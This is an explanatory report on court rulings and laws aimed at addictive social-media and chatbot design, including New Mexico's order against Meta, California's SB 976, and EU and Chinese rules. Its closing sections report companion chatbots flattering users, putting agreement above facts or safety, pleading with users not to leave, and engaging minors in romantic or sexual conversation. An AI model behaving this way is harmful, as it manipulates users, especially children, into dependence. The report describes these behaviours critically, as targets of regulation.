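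Earlier public nuisance cases in New Mexico dealt with a junkyard, a sewage plant and a rowdy dance hall. Meta argued that its apps are private services, but the First Judicial District Court applied a distinction from pollution law. A dirty stream isn't a public nuisance just because it spoils the water of a hundred landowners along its banks, but it becomes one if it closes a public beach or kills fish that anyone may catch. Judge Biedscheid found that the harm from Meta's apps was public in this sense because it had spread to schools, hospitals and the police. An assistant principal testified that pupils constantly checked social media in class. A police commander testified that his staff needed a warrant to open about three-quarters of Meta's reports of suspected child abuse, because nobody at Meta had looked at them first.

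Meta pointed out that other companies contribute to the same problems. The judge agreed, and noted that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish someone's intimate pictures. But a company can be liable for a public nuisance if it is a substantial cause, even if not the only one.

Meta's lawyers argued that if a factory pollutes the air, a court may order it to stop the emissions and clean up, but may not close the factory or obstruct production. Biedscheid accepted this, and the analogy shaped the rest of the ruling. He treated the apps as the factory, the posts and adverts as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

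The analogy works well for some harms. Meta can stop sending notifications at midnight without changing its product, much as a factory can fit a filter to its chimney without changing what it makes. The analogy works badly for ranking, because a feed's product is a ranked list of posts. If the order of the posts causes the harm, removing the harm requires changing the product.

### What the judge ordered

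Meta has to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment and most of the rest for screening. Biedscheid cut the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years, because a longer one would have paid for harms that don't yet exist. He also refused to make Meta pay for new clinics, and reduced the sum to allow for other companies' share of the harm.

He then ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta may not send them notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on school days, except for urgent alerts and messages from people they are connected to. The notification limits are probably the best-supported part of the order, since notifications had drawn two-thirds of teenagers with problematic late-night use into a session. Meta must also hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. The evidence for hiding them is weaker,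 because Instagram's test found no improvement in teenagers' anxiety.

Teenagers may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Instagram and Facebook combined, which is three hours a day in a 30-day month. Most will never reach the limit. The heaviest 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day on it. At that rate, they would run out of time by the 19th day and lose access for the rest of the month. But a monthly limit doesn't stop teenagers from using the apps for ten hours on a Saturday, or from midnight to 2 a.m. every night if they hardly use them otherwise.

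Biedscheid's order bars Meta from recommending a minor's account to any adult who isn't already connected to it, and from letting such adults message minors. He wrote that he was granting no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms, but the first rule limits what a recommendation system may show. Meta can comply by removing minors' accounts from the list after the system has scored them, so the system's objective can stay the same.

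The order also covers Meta's chatbots. It prohibits romantic or sexual conversations between the chatbots and users under 18, and adults' use of the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a child.

All these rules depend on knowing who is under 18. Meta must ask for proof of age when it predicts that a user is under 13, and mark the account for deletion if it receives none within 30 days. Biedscheid concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect data from children to check their ages. He therefore adopted the measures Meta had proposed, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reported that Meta had told Biedscheid in the spring that it would have to withdraw its service from the state if he ordered age verification. Torrez replied that Meta was refusing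 to put children's safety first.

### What he refused to order, and why

The state had also asked Biedscheid to make Meta remove infinite scroll and autoplay, according to *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026). It also wanted changes to the recommendation algorithms and an independent monitor for child safety. He refused all of these requests, although he found that the features made Meta's apps very hard for many teenagers to put down.

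The judge's first objection to the requests about algorithms was that they were "vague and aspirational". The state could have avoided this by asking, for example, that a comment count for no more than five times as much as a like in a teenager's feed, or that predicted viewing time play no part in the ranking score. An inspector could check either rule in an afternoon. But a company can obey a precise rule and get the same result another way. When Facebook cut the weight on reshares but left the weight on comments high, it may just have rewarded posts that bait people into commenting instead of resharing.

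Biedscheid had a similar objection to the monitor, who would have decided which harms to measure and how much of each was acceptable. Meta must instead report to the court twice a year, and he may appoint a monitor later if the two sides keep fighting over a particular requirement.

He was also reluctant to restrict one company's use of features that all its rivals have. If only Instagram lost infinite scroll, teenagers might move to TikTok, which would hurt Meta without helping them. This is a serious concern, but it doesn't explain where he drew the line. He restricted notifications and like counts, which Meta's rivals also use. He also limited teenagers' hours on Meta's apps, which could easily send them to other companies' apps.

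His other reasons better explain where he drew the line between features. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, including many decisions about what to publish. Biedscheid thought infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations were too closely tied to how users see other people's posts, so restricting them might violate the First Amendment, Section 230 or both. Notifications and like counts were less closely tied to the posts.

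Where he felt unable to act directly, he ordered Meta to inform people. Teenagers will see a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, and new teenage users will see a screen about risks or safety tools every day for their first 30 days. This is a weak substitute for direct action, because few people change their settings even when a safer option is available, and teenagers who can't stop scrolling usually already know they have a problem.

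PBS quotes the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley, who was disappointed that the judge had left out features that play a major part in problematic use. Courts may find such features hard to regulate one at a time. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, said the evidence against each will look weak because the harm comes from the combination.

The order sets no deadline for the changes, and Meta has said it will appeal. No court appears to have ruled on an appeal by early December. News From The States reports that Torrez called the judgment historic but criticised the decades-old laws that limit what his office can do.

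### How American courts separate design from content

Section 230 blocks claims that treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a teenager sees a post encouraging self-harm, Section 230 blocks a claim that Instagram should have deleted it, because that claim treats Instagram as the post's publisher. But a claim that Instagram kept waking the teenager with notifications doesn't depend on what any post contained.

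The New Mexico Department of Justice says it planned its case around this distinction, challenging how Meta designed its products rather than suing the company as a publisher. Biedscheid accepted that argument when he held Meta liable, but treated Section 230 as an obstacle when he considered the remedy. It is hard to see why infinite scroll should count as design when the state blames Meta for it, but as publishing when the state asks Meta to remove it.

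On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed an appeal by Meta and TikTok in the thousands of cases over addictive design. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), three judges held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company the right to avoid a trial. A company whose defence fails early on must therefore usually go through the trial before it can appeal. The judges did not decide which features count as design, although many people had hoped for clearer guidance.

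The ruling increases the pressure on companies to settle, because a trial is expensive and puts internal documents in front of a jury. But it doesn't weaken Section 230. The trial judge had already barred claims over some features and called the law "a fairly significant limitation" on the cases. The Ninth Circuit also repeated its usual test, under which Section 230 blocks a claim if the company could meet the alleged duty only by monitoring what other people post.

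### Is a personalised feed speech?

California has gone further than New Mexico's judge was willing to. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars companies from giving children a feed based on information about them unless a parent agrees. Companies can still show posts from accounts a child follows. They must also give parents a tool that, by default, limits a child's access to a personalised feed to one hour a day.

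This comes close to withdrawing the ranking objective for a whole age group, though the law targets personal data rather than engagement. A company could probably still show every child that day's most-liked videos, because that list uses no data about the child watching. That feed would be less absorbing than a personalised one, but it could still reward outrage.

Meta, TikTok and Google asked a federal judge, Edward Davila, to block the rules on personalised feeds. They argued that choosing posts for someone is expression protected by the First Amendment. Davila refused on 5 August, the day before the New Mexico ruling. He wrote in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that a feed built from a user's past behaviour is "merely a mirror" of that user's interests.

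Davila gave the example of a run of cat videos. TikTok shows them because a model has predicted that this user will watch them, not because anyone at the company thinks cats are good, and it would show videos about tractors for the same reason. When TikTok bans hate speech, the ban expresses a judgment by people at the company that such material is bad. The companies replied that people also chose engagement as the goal, but Davila found that this choice conveys no message either.

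The US Supreme Court had left the question open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It treated content moderation as expression, but said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to how users behave. The companies argued that their feeds do more than that, because moderation and personalisation are part of one process. Davila thought the steps were separate, because a company first removes or demotes what its rules forbid, then ranks the rest by what each user is likely to enjoy.

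That is a fair description of a simple feed. It is less convincing when the feed's score includes quality ratings, as Facebook's has done, because a post's rank then depends on the company's opinion of it as well as the user's habits. If higher courts adopt Davila's reasoning, a feed that ranks posts only for engagement will have the weakest constitutional protection. A company might then add quality ratings partly to strengthen its legal position, which could be a welcome side effect.

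Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow to the platforms' free speech rights and to children's ability to find lawful material that they seem to enjoy. The second point doesn't depend on whether ranking is speech. A 15-year-old interested in astronomy will find it harder to discover good videos about it if the app can't use her viewing history, though she can still search for them or follow their creators.

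Critics also argue that design and content can't be separated, because nobody would get hooked on an endless scroll of drying paint. The posts do have to be interesting, but a company can still be responsible for its design, just as a carmaker is responsible for bad brakes even if the crash also required an icy road.

A better test of the separation is whether a company could change the feature without changing which posts people see. Notifications pass easily. Infinite scroll and autoplay mostly pass too, since a feed that stops after every 20 posts can show the same posts in the same order. Ranking fails, because any change to it affects which posts people see. By this test, Biedscheid was right to see a difficulty with algorithms, but he could have ordered limits on infinite scroll and autoplay.

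### Two courts, nearly opposite answers

Rulings on SB 976 and the New Mexico order reach almost opposite conclusions about which changes are safe.

| Measure for minors | New Mexico order | California's SB 976 in the federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| No personalised feed without a parent's consent | The judge refused to change the algorithms | In force during the companies' appeal |
| No notifications at certain hours | Ordered | Blocked in 2024 |
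| Like counts hidden by default | Ordered | Blocked in 2025 |
| Private accounts by default | Ordered | Upheld in 2025 |

Davila's August order recalls his 2024 decision on notifications. In 2025, the federal appeals court upheld the rule on private accounts and said that whether an algorithm's output is speech varies from platform to platform, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*. Particle News' *Ninth Circuit largely upholds California law curbing addictive social media feeds* reports that the court blocked the rule on like counts because it considered it a restriction on content, but Biedscheid thought like counts were among the features least connected with content.

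Part of the difference is that a legislature wrote SB 976 for every company, whereas Biedscheid was making rules for one company. Covering every company addresses his worry about competition but not his worry about free speech. He suggested that legislators should deal with infinite scroll and autoplay, but the First Amendment binds them too. State legislators also can't override Section 230, which only Congress can change.

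Companies face a further risk if courts treat a feed as neither speech nor publishing. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes an expected trade-off between First Amendment and Section 230 protection. If ranking is the company's own expression, the First Amendment should protect it, but Section 230 shouldn't, because it covers only what other people provide. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned similarly in 2024, when it allowed a lawsuit over TikTok's promotion of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died. Davila's ruling suggests that companies could lose First Amendment protection without gaining protection under Section 230.

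Meta asked for a stay pending appeal, saying that its arguments at least raised "serious questions" (MLex, *Meta seeks stay of Calif. social-media addiction law pending appeal*, 2026). Davila again refused to block the law during the appeal, because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). For now, a company must follow the rules on feeds only if it actually knows that a user is a child. From 1 January 2027 it will also have to check ages under state regulations, so the law should begin to affect many more teenagers.

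### What the European Commission can order

The Digital Services Act leaves less room to argue about whether ranking is design or content, because it lists changes to recommendation systems among the ways platforms can reduce risks. A company can still argue that a particular demand is disproportionate or restricts free expression, but it can't claim that ranking is outside the law.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommendation system. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendations. TikTok called the Commission's account false and meritless, and said it would challenge the findings. On 6 November, the Commission issued its preliminary finding against the "For You"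 feed, making the ranking system itself the main subject of a case.

Meta faces similar accusations. According to PPC Land, the Commission issued preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook on 10 July 2026. They cover the same four features, including the three that Biedscheid declined to act on. Earlier findings, issued on 29 April, concerned Meta's methods for keeping out children under 13.

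A preliminary finding is an accusation, so neither company has to change anything yet. Each company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing. It can also offer commitments, such as a different default feed, and the Commission can end the case by making them binding. Otherwise, after consulting a board of national regulators, the Commission may decide that the company has broken the law. It can then order the company to comply by a deadline, fine it up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover if it still doesn't comply. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

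There is no deadline for a final decision. X's €120 million fine came about 17 months after the preliminary findings in that case. At the same pace, a decision on the "For You" feed would come in spring 2028, and an appeal could take years more.

The Commission can act faster when it sees an urgent risk of serious harm. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, which gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission threatened to order a suspension of the rewards, and TikTok suspended them within days. That August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently. The programme was much easier to withdraw than the "For You" feed would be, because it was only weeks old when the Commission stepped in, few people depended on it and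 TikTok had little revenue to lose.

The Act also allows a whole service to be suspended, but only as a last resort. The breach must be continuing and causing serious harm that other powers can't prevent, and it must involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The Commission then asks the regulator in the company's home country (Ireland for both TikTok and Meta) to seek a court order. The court can restrict access for four weeks at a time. An addictive feed would rarely involve such a crime, so this power offers little help against compulsive use.

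### The proposed KIDS Act

A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would limit the use of engagement signals and restrict chatbots. Rules about signals are easier to check than a general duty to reduce risk, because an inspector can compare them with the list of predictions that go into a feed's score.

The two posts from the beginning show how such a rule could work. With a comment weight of 30, the cycle-lane post scored 0.095 and the holiday photograph 0.050. If the company could no longer count predicted comments, only the likes would remain, and the photograph would rank higher, with 0.020 to the cycle-lane post's 0.005. The company could get round the rule by using a permitted signal that rises and falls with the forbidden one. For example, people who are about to join an argument may first open the comments, so a feed that counts those clicks could promote many of the same posts. To prevent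 this, the rule would also have to cover close substitutes.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the KIDS Act before it can take effect. The Digital Services Act took almost two years from proposal to adoption, and companies then had more time to prepare.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's main law on companion chatbots, SB 243, came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If people could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must tell them it is software. The company must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services.

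When the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

None of this stops a company from training a chatbot to maximise return visits. A reminder every three hours wouldn't reach someone who has six half-hour conversations. An early version of the bill would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines also use, but legislators removed that rule.

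A second California bill, AB 1064, came closer to regulating the objective. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritise agreeing with them over facts or their safety, or engagement over its safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. His objection was reasonable, because almost any chatbot will eventually flatter someone. A law could instead set a maximum rate of flattery on a standard test, but someone would have to keep updating the test as companies learned to pass it.

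China's internet regulator proposed a broader set of rules in December 2025. The draft would bar providers of humanlike chatbots from making emotional dependence, addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. After two hours of continuous use, the chatbot would have to suggest a break. Companion chatbots would have to let users leave easily, which would rule out the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found when users said goodbye. If a user talked explicitly about suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation.

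The draft also required companies to give notice before they withdrew a feature, a protection that Replika's users and the first people to lose GPT-4o didn't have. The rule on design goals has a weakness, because a company can create dependence without intending to. A regulator would do better to measure users' dependence than to examine the designers' intentions.

### What each power can reach

| Legal tool | Features | Objective | Who can use the system | Whole service |
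|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico order against Meta | Notifications and like counts | No | Limits under-18s to 90 hours a month | No |
| California's SB 976 | Default time limit | Only personalisation, for under-18s without a parent's consent | No | No |
| Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes, once the Commission makes a final decision | Can require better age checks | Temporary, in extreme cases |
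| Proposed KIDS Act | Restrictions on chatbots | Limits on engagement signals | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| California's SB 243 | Reminders and crisis procedures | No | No | No |
| China's draft chatbot rules | Breaks and easy exits | Bans dependence as a design goal | Extra protection for minors | Suspension for serious breaches |

American courts can most easily change peripheral features, such as notifications, and can do so fairly quickly once a state wins. The Digital Services Act can require changes to the objective a system optimises, for adults as well as children, but no final decision about a feed has yet tested that power. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, observes that the New Mexico order is more rigid than the flexible duties in proposed American laws. Rigid rules suit features because it is easy to check whether, for example, a notification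 arrived at midnight. A flexible duty suits an objective better because the company can change its formula faster than a judge can rewrite an order.

Legislators can also bar a group of users, as Australia has tried to do, but the results there show that such a ban depends heavily on enforcement. Shutting down a whole service is the hardest step for a democratic government to take, though it is the easiest for a company. Meta could leave New Mexico at any time without anyone's permission, and its threat to do so gave the judge another reason to be cautious about what he ordered.
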